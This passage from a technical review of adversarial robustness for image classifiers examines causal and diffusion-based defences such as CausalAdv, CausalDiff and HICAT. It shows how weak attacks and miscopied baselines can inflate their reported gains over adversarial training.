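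*Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (2023) also uses an instrumental variable, but its instrument is the change that an attack makes to an image's features. It uses this change to estimate causal features, then applies a penalty that keeps the features of attacked images close to them. It adds the penalty to existing defences, including standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and AWP, and its tests include AutoAttack. An instrument has to be independent of the hidden common causes, which is harder to arrange here than with random noise because PGD computes its change from the image, the label and the network.

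### Bottleneck distillation without a causal claim

Kuang and colleagues combined an information bottleneck with adversarial training, without making causal claims. Their method, information bottleneck distillation (IBD), trains a student network using a larger teacher network that has already been adversarially trained.

VIB pulls the features of every image towards the same standard normal distribution, CEB pulls them towards one point per class, and IBD pulls them towards the teacher's features for that image. If the student and teacher distributions both have a variance of 1, the KL divergence between them is half the squared distance between their means, so in practice the compression term penalizes the squared distance between student and teacher features. For a student feature of 1.5 and a teacher feature of 2, the penalty is 0.125. VIB's penalty would be 1.125 because it measures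 the distance from zero.

With h for the student's class probabilities and y_T for the teacher's probabilities on the natural image, the loss is

(1 − α) · CE(h(x), y_T) + α · CE(h(x′), y_T) + β · Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖ Tᵢ(x′) − Sⱼ(x′) ‖²

Tᵢ and Sⱼ are features from layer i of the teacher and layer j of the student, resized to match, and the learned attention weights Aᵢⱼ determine which layers are compared. The penalty applies to information about the image that the teacher's features lack. If the teacher's features contain much information about the background, the student's may too.

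Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*. This gives two sets of AutoAttack results for ResNet-18. HBaR and InfoAT add bottleneck terms to adversarial training without using a teacher. RSLAD learns from a robust teacher's predictions and has no bottleneck term.

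| Method | CIFAR-10, Kuang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Takahashi and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Kuang and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Takahashi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 47.73 | 47.76 | 24.01 | 25.48 |
| TRADES | 49.58 | 49.75 | 25.27 | 24.94 |
| CEB | 48.87 | – | 25.36 | – |
| HBaR | 49.77 | 49.75 | 26.62 | 25.25 |
| InfoAT | 49.92 | 49.78 | 26.76 | 25.52 |
| RSLAD | 51.52 | 51.49 | 26.73 | 28.39 |
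| IBD | 52.11 | 51.78 | 29.21 | 29.04 |

On CIFAR-10, the bottleneck terms without a teacher add one or two points to the Mądry method and end up close to TRADES. IBD gains more than four points, but RSLAD gains nearly as much, so most of the improvement seems to come from the robust teacher. IBD's lead over RSLAD is 0.6 points in the original results and 0.3 in the reproduction. On CIFAR-100 it shrinks from 2.5 points to about 0.7, mainly because RSLAD scored higher in the reproduction. The comparison with standard adversarial training is also uneven, since the student benefits from a second, larger network.

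IBD shows little robust overfitting. Its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 52.11% at the best checkpoint to 52.05% at the last, while the Mądry method's fell from 47.73% to 41.58%. RSLAD was almost as stable, falling from 51.52% to 51.36%, so this benefit probably also comes from the teacher.

Takahashi and colleagues also found that, with the usual weight decay on all parameters, the attention weights became equal after about a dozen epochs and so no longer selected which layers to compare. Removing the attention module from IBD left clean accuracy at 83.25% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.81% to 51.93%. Adding a second teacher, trained only on natural images, raised clean accuracy to 84.02%, with 51.89% under AutoAttack, but training took about one and a half times as long.

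## Separating content from style with a generative model

Every loss so far trains a network to map an image straight to a label. A generative model instead learns how a label and other hidden causes produce an image, and classifies a new image by finding the causes that explain it best. If the model keeps content and style apart, it could attribute an attacker's perturbation to style and leave the label unchanged. Deep CAMA, an early method of this kind, works poorly on natural photographs. CausalDiff, a newer one, reports much higher robust accuracy than any causal method above, but its tests leave out the attacks that lowered the accuracy of similar defences the most.

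### Deep CAMA

In *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020), Zhang, Zhang and Li divide the causes of an image into its label, manipulations that someone could apply, and everything else. For a handwritten digit, the manipulations include shifts and rotations, and the other causes include handwriting. The label directly causes the image in their graph, whereas in CausalAdv's graph, content causes both the label and the image.

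Deep CAMA is a variational autoencoder. Its decoder turns a label y, a manipulation code m and a code z for the other causes into an image, and its encoder estimates the codes from an image. Training on unmodified images fixes m at zero and maximises

average over z of log p(x | y, z, m = 0) + log p(y) − KL( q(z | x, y, m = 0) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the last keeps the encoder's estimate q of z close to a standard distribution p(z). Together the terms give a lower bound on the log-probability of the image and its label.

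To classify an image, the model estimates this log-probability for every label and compares the results. If the estimate is −80 for "3", −82 for "8" and far lower for the rest, the probability of "3" is 0.88.

The model can also adapt to manipulated test images without their labels. Fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to these images by updating only the parts of the network that deal with m. On MNIST, 1% of the shifted test images was enough to learn a vertical shift. Fine-tuning on horizontal shifts did not reduce accuracy on vertical ones, but adding horizontally shifted images to an ordinary network's training data could.

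Deep CAMA also kept more accuracy than an ordinary network under FGSM and PGD on MNIST, and fine-tuning added another 20 to 40 points. But Zhang, Zhang and Li fine-tuned on all the attacked test images, which gives the defender a large sample of the attack before it classifies anything. In a similar test on photographs, they measured accuracy on the same attacked images before and after fine-tuning, so the attack did not account for the fine-tuning, as an adaptive attack would.

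That test used only the aeroplanes and frogs of CIFAR-10, because classifiers of this type reach less than 50% clean accuracy on all ten classes. With two classes, Deep CAMA reached 88.85% and an ordinary network reached 95.60%. Fine-tuning usually raised accuracy under attack by 5 to 8 points, but it failed against PGD with a large perturbation limit.

Low clean accuracy makes robustness hard to interpret, because a weak classifier has little accuracy to lose. The NeurIPS meta-review (2020) suggested that Deep CAMA's low accuracy might explain its apparent robustness, and also called the causal side of the paper "somewhat decorative". TRADES classifies more CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack than Deep CAMA does with no attack.

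In *CausalDiff*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured 32.19% accuracy on clean images and 3.38% under AutoAttack, using all ten classes. The AutoAttack figure is far below the 23.3% average that Ness and colleagues found with other attacks. Zhang, Zhang and Li write that their own design excludes gradient-based attacks because these depend on the label and the model under attack.

### CausalDiff's two codes

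CausalDiff replaces the autoencoder's decoder with a diffusion model, which generates much better images. During training, an image is mixed with Gaussian noise ε, and a network learns to predict ε from the mixture x_t, where the step t sets the amount of noise. The model then generates a new image by starting from pure noise and repeatedly removing a little of the predicted noise.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues give this network a content code c and a style code z, both of which an encoder computes from the image. In each layer, the codes change the features h as follows:

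h′ = scale(z) · h + shift(c)

A feature of 2, scaled by 1.5 and then shifted by −1, becomes 2. Letting content shift the features while style only scales them is a design choice that does not follow from the graph. AdvBN, for example, treats both the mean and the variance of a feature as style.

### The causal information bottleneck, term by term

The loss starts from the mutual information between what the data contain, image X and label Y, and the two codes:

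I(X, Y; C, Z) = I(X; C, Z) + I(Y; C) − I(C; Z) − I(X; Y)

The last term does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. The term I(C; Z) is meant to separate content from style, but it does not belong in the equation. Suppose all four variables equal the result of the same fair coin toss. The left side is then 1 bit, while the right side is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0. One step of the derivation treats the codes as independent, which would make I(C; Z) zero, but another allows them to be dependent. Penalising their dependence may still be sensible, but the penalty is added to the objective rather than derived from it.

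As in an ordinary information bottleneck, a further term limits what the codes contain about the image. The loss for one image is

α · ‖ ε_θ(x_t, t, c, z) − ε ‖² + γ · CE(f(c), y) + η · Î(c; z) + λ · KL( p(c, z | x) ‖ N(0, I) )

- The first term is the error in the predicted noise, ε_θ, which falls when the codes help to reconstruct the image. Its weight is 1.
- The cross-entropy makes the content code predict the label, with a weight of 0.01.
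- Î estimates the mutual information between the codes. A small network learns to predict c from z, and the estimate is its average log-probability on true pairs minus that on shuffled pairs. If these are −10 and −12, the estimate is 2. The weight is only 0.00001, because larger values made the diffusion model collapse.
- The KL term, with a weight of 0.01, discourages the codes from storing unnecessary detail.

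This loss pushes label information out of the style code z but does not push style out of the content code c. The classifier takes c as input, so c needs to be free of style. If c contained everything about the image and z contained nothing, the codes would be independent, c would predict the label, and the network could still reconstruct the image from c. Only the limited way in which c enters the network discourages this outcome.

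The separation term helped in the paper's ablation. Without purification, accuracy under AutoAttack was 69.14% with the term and 65.04% without it. The evaluation appears to have used 512 test images, so the difference is 21 images.

### Classifying by search

At test time CausalDiff works in three stages:

1. It purifies the image by taking five gradient steps that change the pixels to lower the diffusion model's error, which makes the image more probable under the model.
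2. The encoder proposes codes for the purified image, and ten more gradient steps adjust them so that they reconstruct it better.
3. A classifier predicts the label from the content code alone.

The search over codes appears to greatly improve robustness. Using the encoder's codes directly gives 91.99% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding the search, still without purification, gives 91.21% clean accuracy and 69.14% under AutoAttack.

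That jump is suspicious, because the search uses a learning rate of 0.00001. Even with the usual momentum, moving a number in the code by 0.1 over ten steps would require gradients in the hundreds. If the codes barely move, the classifier gives nearly the same answers as without the search, so a real gain of 69 points is implausible. The search may instead have obstructed the attack's gradients. Running the images that fool the encoder through the full pipeline would test this with little computation.

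### Reported results

The CIFAR-10 tests used AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. They also used StAdv, which moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours, with a limit of 0.05. The paper mentions a random sample of 512 test images in connection with GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. CausalDiff's CIFAR-10 percentages also correspond to whole numbers of images out of 512.

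The adversarially trained network in the table also learned from images generated by a diffusion model. DiffPure adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model. LM-EDM purifies an image by making it more probable under a diffusion model. RDC does the same, then chooses the label for which a diffusion model assigns the image the highest probability.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ | AutoAttack, ℓ2 | StAdv |
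|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 93.36 | 70.90 | 69.73 | 2.93 |
| DiffPure | 87.50 | 53.12 | 75.59 | 12.89 |
| LM-EDM | 87.89 | 71.68 | 75.00 | 87.50 |
| RDC | 89.85 | 75.67 | 82.03 | 89.45 |
| CausalDiff, purification only | 83.20 | 74.61 | 75.59 | 82.23 |
| CausalDiff, code search only | 91.21 | 69.14 | 84.96 | 91.21 |
| CausalDiff | 90.23 | 83.01 | 86.33 | 89.84 |

CausalDiff leads under both versions of AutoAttack. Its headline figure of 86.39% averages the three attacks, so it depends partly on StAdv, where adversarial training does very badly. But StAdv fooled the full method on only about two images, and the version with only the code search on none. LM-EDM and RDC also lost almost no accuracy to it. Since this white-box attack defeats an adversarially trained network on nearly every image, it is probably not working properly against these other methods.

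The causal baselines also perform much worse than in their original papers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues list CausalAdv-T at 8.76% under AutoAttack, while the CausalAdv paper reports 54.09%.

On CIFAR-100, CausalDiff reached 56.25% under AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit, compared with 53.12% for RDC and 42.67% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was much lower, at 65.62% compared with 80.47% and 75.22%. The figures for CausalDiff, RDC and DiffPure all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128, which suggests that they were tested on 128 images. If so, CausalDiff classified four more images correctly than RDC under attack.

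On GTSRB, CausalDiff scored 97.85% on clean images and 80.86% under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 versions of AutoAttack. The best adversarially trained network scored 92.58% on clean images, 74.78% under ℓ∞ and 80.47% under ℓ2, so CausalDiff's lead under ℓ2 is 0.39 points, or two images. In fog, CausalDiff scored 86.13% and the adversarially trained network scored 78.13%.

### Why these defences are hard to attack

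An attacker needs to know how a small change to a pixel affects the final prediction. One backward pass is enough to compute this for an ordinary network, but if a defence runs a diffusion model many times, the backward pass has to go through every run, and storing all the intermediate results can exceed a GPU's memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) found that standard software could fit no more than 150 of one purifier's 1,500 steps in memory.

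Many evaluations therefore approximate the gradient. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the purifier normally to get a prediction, but computes gradients as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. This is reasonable for a light blur, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images substantially, which *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives as the reason BPDA fails against them. DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards in time. Numerical errors can make the result inaccurate.

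A purifier also adds fresh noise each time, so an attack that works once may fail on the next run. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradients over several runs. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this averaging can itself weaken the attack.

The result also depends on how many times the tester runs the defence. If an attacked image fools the defence in 20% of runs, a single run classifies it correctly 80% of the time, and a majority vote over 50 runs nearly always does. But an attacker who can submit the image ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

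### What stronger attacks found

DiffPure's measured robustness depends heavily on the attack used. Its original evaluation reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with adjoint gradients. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shortened purifier. On 512 images, accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA, 63.60% under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. They recommended PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for evaluating diffusion-based purification.

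Du and colleagues then computed exact gradients by saving only the intermediate images and recalculating the rest during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. DiffPure's accuracy on 510 images fell to 42.75%.

This matters for CausalDiff because its other main test was BPDA with EOT, where it scored 88.48%. Four of the six defences it beat in that test have been tested against stronger attacks with the same 8/255 limit, either before or since.

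| Defence | BPDA with EOT, as listed for CausalDiff's comparison | Stronger attack | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based purifier | 54.90 | 6.08 | Du and colleagues |
| ADP | 70.01 | 33.48 | Lee and Kim |
| GDMP | 76.22 | 24.06 | Lee and Kim |
| DiffPure | 81.40 | 42.75 | Du and colleagues |

Du and colleagues used a version of the energy-based purifier with smoother activations, and it scored 49.80% under BPDA. All four defences lost more than 35 points. DiffPure scored highest under both kinds of attack, but GDMP fell from second to third, behind ADP.

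Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, removed the protection that comes from randomness by using the same random noise to attack and test a diffusion purifier. Accuracy fell to 23.7%, compared with 71.9% under ordinary PGD and 59.3% with EOT. A real attacker usually cannot know the noise in advance, so 23.7% is pessimistic for a deployed system, but it is a better measure of what purification does apart from hiding gradients.

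They also found that purification moves attacked images further from the originals. The average ℓ2 distance grew from 1.08 to 3.64, so the purifier was not simply undoing the attack. With the random noise fixed, robustness came from the purifier compressing nearby images towards each other, and accuracy rose from 8.6% with 50 noise steps to 35.3% with 150. CausalDiff's purifier uses only the first 50 noise levels, and the paper credits this choice with raising accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.32% to 74.61%. The two kinds of purifier work differently, but a 21-point gain from using less noise should be tested with the random noise fixed.

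In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) corrected several gradient errors in earlier attacks and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications failed. Robustness dropped below 17.19%. A different attack, which spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels, reduced robustness to nearly zero even when the defence took a majority vote. That attack limits visible differences instead of using the usual norms, so its result is not comparable with the others.

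Evaluation errors can also make a defence look weaker than it is. Du and colleagues retested images from an earlier attack, *DiffAttack*, with 50 purifications each. DiffPure's accuracy was 61.57%, compared with the 46.88% first reported. An evaluation that stops as soon as the defence fails on one random run can count a chance failure as a successful attack.

One error that Kassis and colleagues describe could affect CausalDiff directly. CausalDiff's purification and code search both take gradient steps, so an attacker has to differentiate those gradients, but standard software leaves out such second derivatives by default. Zhang, Chen and colleagues say that their white-box attacks backpropagate through the whole pipeline, but they mention neither second derivatives nor averaging over the random noise in the AutoAttack tests. AutoAttack's Square Attack needs no gradients, which offers some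 protection against this error, though its random search also struggles when the same image gets different scores on each run.

No other group appears to have published an attack on CausalDiff. The most useful test would be PGD with EOT and exact gradients, including second derivatives, followed by repeated runs on each attacked image. Until such a test is done, 83.01% is best read as an upper limit on CausalDiff's robust accuracy.

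### The cost of inference

CausalDiff takes 4.97 seconds to classify one CIFAR-10 image on an NVIDIA A6000 GPU. DiffPure takes 2.22 seconds, and an ordinary WRN-70-16 takes 0.011 seconds. The code search takes up nearly all of CausalDiff's time, since purification and classification alone take 0.29 seconds. Classifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images one at a time would take CausalDiff almost 14 hours and the ordinary network under two minutes.

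The long running time also discourages thorough testing. An attack with 100 steps and 20 noise samples per step needs 2,000 runs of the defence, which take 2.8 hours per image, not counting the backward passes. Processing images in batches would reduce this, but the running time still helps explain why these papers test only a few hundred images.

Newer work still uses diffusion models, but mostly without the causal codes. *TARO* (2026) also optimises the image at test time. Under Kassis and colleagues' smooth-change attack, it was substantially more robust than a version of DiffPure that fell to 0.0%, although the test used only 64 images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) instead uses the diffusion model during training, to supply extra images and features for an adversarially trained classifier to match. No diffusion model runs at test time,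 so standard attacks are a fair test.

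## Reported gains compared with standard adversarial training

Under AutoAttack, most losses that deal with style or background improve robust accuracy by 0.1 to 2.7 points over a baseline from the same paper. Ordinary choices, such as when to stop training, network size and the number of training images, often change robust accuracy by more than that. Two causal methods report much larger gains, but one was compared with a weak baseline and the other has not been tested against the attacks most likely to defeat it.

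### Gains under AutoAttack

All the networks in this table trained on adversarial examples. The last two columns give the change from the baseline in percentage points.

| Method | What it adds | Baseline | Dataset and network | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-M | Style head | Madry | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | +1.98 | −1.39 |
| CausalAdv-T | Style head | TRADES | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | +1.63 | −0.13 |
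| DHAT | Background subtraction | UIAT | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +0.93 | +1.01 |
| HICAT | Gated background subtraction | UIAT | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | +2.39 | +2.98 |
| HICAT | Gated background subtraction | UIAT | ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | +2.67 | +4.48 |
| HICAT | Gated background subtraction | Its own base loss | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +2.04 | +1.18 |
| AIR | Style penalty in pre-training | ACL | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.42 | +0.28 |
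| AIR | Style penalty in pre-training | DynACL | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.08 | +0.28 |
| CiiV | Masks and a causal penalty | PGD training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +11.03 | −2.59 |
| DIAL-KL | Domain classifier, no causal term | TRADES | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| UIAT | Confident targets, no causal term | TRADES | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.23 | +2.56 |
| AR-AT | Feature alignment, no causal term | TRADES | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.48 | +6.57 |

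The AIR figures are for full fine-tuning on attacked images. With only a linear classifier on top, ACL gained up to 1.5 points.

CiiV's gain is far larger than the others, but its baseline was weak. The gain would fall from 11.0 points to 6.5 if measured against the baseline of Kuang and colleagues.

HICAT has the next largest gains. The comparison with its own base loss is the most controlled of the three because only HICAT's added terms differ, but the results may contain about half a point of noise.

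CausalAdv has the best comparison with the two standard objectives because Zhang and colleagues trained the Madry and TRADES baselines themselves. Their TRADES network reached 52.46%, slightly below the published network's 53.08%. CausalAdv-T beats their network by 1.6 points and the published one by 1.0. AWP, which has no causal term, beats the published network by 3.1 points on the same architecture.

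### Methods trained without adversarial examples

CausalIB and CausalDiff do not train on attacked images, and CiiV also has a version that doesn't. All the figures here are for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Compared with | AutoAttack | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalIB, AlexNet | Plain bottleneck (VIB) | +10.1 | −0.2 |
| CausalIB, WRN-34-10 | Madry, from the CausalAdv paper | −14.9 | +6.0 |
| CiiV, ResNet-18 | PGD training | +0.05 | about +3 |
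| CausalDiff | RDC, another diffusion defence | +7.3 | +0.4 |
| CausalDiff | Adversarial training with generated images | +12.1 | −3.1 |

CausalIB improves a lot on a weak baseline but remains far behind adversarial training. CiiV's reported results nearly matched those of adversarial training, but Hua and colleagues did not reproduce this when they retrained CiiV.

CausalDiff is the only one that reports a large lead over adversarial training. Its result does not belong on the usual leaderboard, though. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, maintain a public ranking of defences by AutoAttack accuracy, and they accept a defence only if it meets three conditions:

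- its gradients with respect to the image are in general not zero;
- it gives the same output each time for the same image;
- it runs no optimisation loop when it classifies.

They explain that defences outside these limits often make gradient attacks harder without becoming much more robust. CausalDiff's random noise would exclude it, and so would its search for codes.

### Early stopping and training settings

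Early stopping avoids the eight-point rise in robust test error that Rice and colleagues measured, and it requires no new loss. Their early-stopped network, trained with the Madry loss, reaches 53.42% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for TRADES. Their network is wider (WRN-34-20 instead of WRN-34-10), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, but Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues also conclude in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) that early stopping gives the Madry loss improvements similar to those of TRADES.

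CausalAdv's gains also depend on the choice of checkpoint. On WRN-34-10, CausalAdv-T leads TRADES under PGD-20 by 0.7 points when each method uses its best checkpoint and by 3.1 points when each uses its last. The larger lead mostly reflects how much TRADES overfits late in training, so reporting only last checkpoints would overstate the benefit of the style terms.

Settings that researchers often report only in an appendix can affect results just as much. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, found that these settings varied widely between published methods. They report that a slight change in one of them, weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points, enough to hide the effect of most new losses. CausalAdv's CIFAR networks used a weight decay of 0.0002 and HICAT's used 0.0005,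 so comparing their results directly would mix the effect of the loss with that of the settings.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses the averaged network for testing. It raised AR-AT's accuracy under AutoAttack by 3.3 points on WRN-34-10, more than any gain in the first table except CiiV's. Gowal and colleagues put the usual benefit lower, at about one point, similar to the gain they credit to TRADES.

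*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) charts how the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose. The published network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%. Later networks reached 57.20% with careful tuning, 60.07% with better use of data augmentation, and 61.10% with a redesigned architecture. The redesigned network has 147 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the WRN-70-16 in the same chart. Several things changed between these networks, so no single step measures the effect of one choice, but most of the 17-point rise came from changes other than a new loss.

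### Generated images

More training images help more than any of these settings. Gowal and colleagues found a way to obtain them without collecting new photographs:

1. Train a generative model and an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.
2. Generate new images and let the classifier label them.
3. Run adversarial training on a mixture of original and generated images.

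With ŷ for the label that the ordinary classifier gives a generated image, the loss is

α · average over real images of max CE( f(x + δ), y ) + (1 − α) · average over generated images of max CE( f(x + δ), ŷ )

Each maximum is over the allowed changes δ. This is the loss of Mądry and colleagues on a larger dataset. The weight on the real images is α, and when α is 1, the loss reduces to theirs.

Gowal and colleagues tested crude synthetic images before realistic ones. For each class, they fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which look like coloured blurs. Training on 80% real images and 20% blurs raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points on WRN-28-10, and every mixture with between 50% and 90% real images helped. They attribute the gains to the blurs' variety, which adds something the training set lacks, whereas ordinary augmentations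 stay close to the originals.

DHAT's gain over UIAT on the same architecture is also 0.93 points. DHAT may work for a different reason, but a gain of that size is weak evidence for any particular theory of why networks are fragile.

Robust accuracy improves much more when the generated images are realistic. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares generators on WRN-28-10. Images from a diffusion model added 6.29 points of robust accuracy, while images from BigGAN and VDVAE, two other kinds of generator, added 1.55 and 1.07. Training on a million generated images alone also worked better than training on the 50,000 real ones alone.

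Generated images also reduce robust overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), the training loss of a network trained without them approached zero in the final epochs, a sign that it had memorised the training set. Adding generated images narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A smaller gap on attacked images is also one of the main reported benefits of DHAT and HICAT, so generated images compete with those methods on this measure too.

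### Larger networks and the current leaders

Croce and colleagues list these CIFAR-10 results for a limit of 8/255.

| Training | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | WRN-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| Madry loss, early stopping | WRN-34-20 | 85.34 | 53.42 |
| AWP | WRN-34-10 | 85.36 | 56.17 |
| Tuned settings, no extra images | WRN-70-16 | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| Tuned settings, extra real images | WRN-70-16 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
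| 100 million generated images | ResNet-18 | 87.35 | 58.50 |
| 100 million generated images | WRN-28-10 | 87.50 | 63.38 |
| 100 million generated images | WRN-70-16 | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| Better diffusion models | WRN-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| Better diffusion models | WRN-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 300 million generated images | WRN-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

The three rows for 100 million generated images come from Gowal and colleagues. Their slightly modified ResNet-18 is about four points more robust than HICAT, which reached 54.56% on the much larger WRN-28-10 without generated images. Moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 added 2.7 points. On WRN-70-16, generated images added 9.0 points to the best earlier result without extra data, so the images mattered more than network size.

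The last row is the model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which still ranked first on the leaderboard in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). The 98 CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the same leaderboard for this limit were all published by 2024, so the ranking has changed little since.

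The leaderboard's downloadable collection has 75 robust networks for this setting. None uses CausalAdv, DIAL, UIAT, DHAT or HICAT, so these methods lack the independent AutoAttack run that comes with an entry.

The large networks are not a fair baseline for a loss tested on 50,000 images, since they take far more compute to train. A causal term might also improve results at that scale, because a method like CausalAdv could use generated images too. Training two networks on the same millions of images, one with the term and one without, would test this. HICAT comes closest to that comparison.

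### HICAT beside large-scale training

Luo and colleagues added up to 200,000 generated images to CIFAR-10 and trained with HICAT for 100 epochs. Their WRN-70-16 model reached 62.17% accuracy under AutoAttack. They list 62.20% for Gowal and colleagues, who used 100 million images and 2,000 epochs, so HICAT appears to match that result with a small fraction of the data and training.

However, the baseline is wrong. Gowal and colleagues reported 66.10%, which matches the leaderboard. All four large-scale results in the comparison differ from the leaderboard. The two Pang results come from *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), which used one million generated images.

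| Baseline | Clean, as listed for HICAT | Clean, leaderboard | AutoAttack, as listed for HICAT | AutoAttack, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, WRN-70-16 | 88.94 | 88.74 | 62.20 | 66.10 |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 87.37 | 87.50 | 61.38 | 63.38 |
| Pang, WRN-70-16 | 88.70 | 89.01 | 60.20 | 63.35 |
| Pang, WRN-28-10 | 88.02 | 88.61 | 57.52 | 61.04 |

The listed robust accuracies are 2.0 to 3.9 points too low. A stronger attack on the published networks could not explain all of the differences, because the clean accuracies also differ, and attacks don't affect clean accuracy. Luo and colleagues may have retrained the baselines or copied the numbers from another source, but they describe the Gowal figure as the reported result.

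By the leaderboard figures, HICAT is 3.9 points behind Gowal and colleagues on WRN-70-16 and 2.1 points behind on WRN-28-10. It is 1.2 points behind Pang's network on WRN-70-16 and 0.3 points ahead on WRN-28-10. HICAT's clean accuracy is still higher, at 91.08% compared with 88.74% for Gowal's larger network, and its training is much shorter, but image quality may account for some of these advantages. For the generated images in a related test, Luo and colleagues cite *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, whose generator is newer than the one Gowal and colleagues used. With the newer images, the leaderboard result for WRN-28-10 rose from 63.38% to 67.31%, although other details of training may have changed too.

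HICAT's own results also show how much the extra images contribute. On WRN-28-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack rises as follows:

| Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.92 | 54.56 |
| 5,000 | 86.74 | 55.38 |
| 50,000 | 89.85 | 58.11 |
| 100,000 | 90.18 | 59.96 |
| 200,000 | 90.61 | 61.32 |

The 200,000 images add 6.8 points, almost three times HICAT's lead over UIAT when neither method uses them. Luo and colleagues do not report results for UIAT, TRADES or the Madry method with these images and 100 epochs of training, so it is unclear how much of the 61.32% is due to HICAT.

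Two further comparisons have similar problems. In one, Luo and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 networks with 500,000 unlabelled photographs, following *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). HICAT reached 57.55% and beat every baseline in their table. But the table omits the network from the 2019 paper, which scores 59.53% on the leaderboard with the same architecture. The leaderboard also lists AWP with extra data at 60.04%, whereas Luo and colleagues list it at 53.80%.

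The other comparison used WRN-34-10 without generated or unlabelled images. HICAT scored 56.20%, DHAT 54.48% and AWP 53.90%. The published AWP network has the same architecture and scores 56.17%, which reduces HICAT's lead over AWP from 2.3 points to 0.03. All the methods were trained on the same schedule, which is a good reason to retrain baselines, but a shared schedule can leave a baseline well below its best and so exaggerate a new method's gain.

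Mistakes in copied baselines also occur outside causal work. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a system for automated robustness testing, lists Pang's WRN-70-16 network at 71.07%. On the leaderboard, that figure belongs to a different network by Peng and colleagues.

### How the gain changes with the attack

A few steps of PGD are enough to show that a defence fails, but are much less useful for measuring a difference of a point or two between defences. The next table compares gains under PGD-20 with gains under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

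| Method and baseline | Gain under PGD-20 | Gain under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CausalAdv-M over Madry, WRN-34-10 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| CausalAdv-T over TRADES, WRN-34-10 | +0.7 | +1.6 |
| DHAT over UIAT, WRN-28-10 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| HICAT over UIAT, WRN-28-10 | +3.3 | +2.4 |
| DIAL-KL over TRADES, WRN-34-10 | +1.8 | +0.7 |
| UIAT over TRADES, ResNet-18 | +2.4 | +0.2 |
| CausalIB over VIB, AlexNet | +13.1 | +10.1 |

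Most of the gains shrink, some by more than half. CausalAdv is the exception, although it is uncertain whether its AutoAttack figures were obtained with the published loss.

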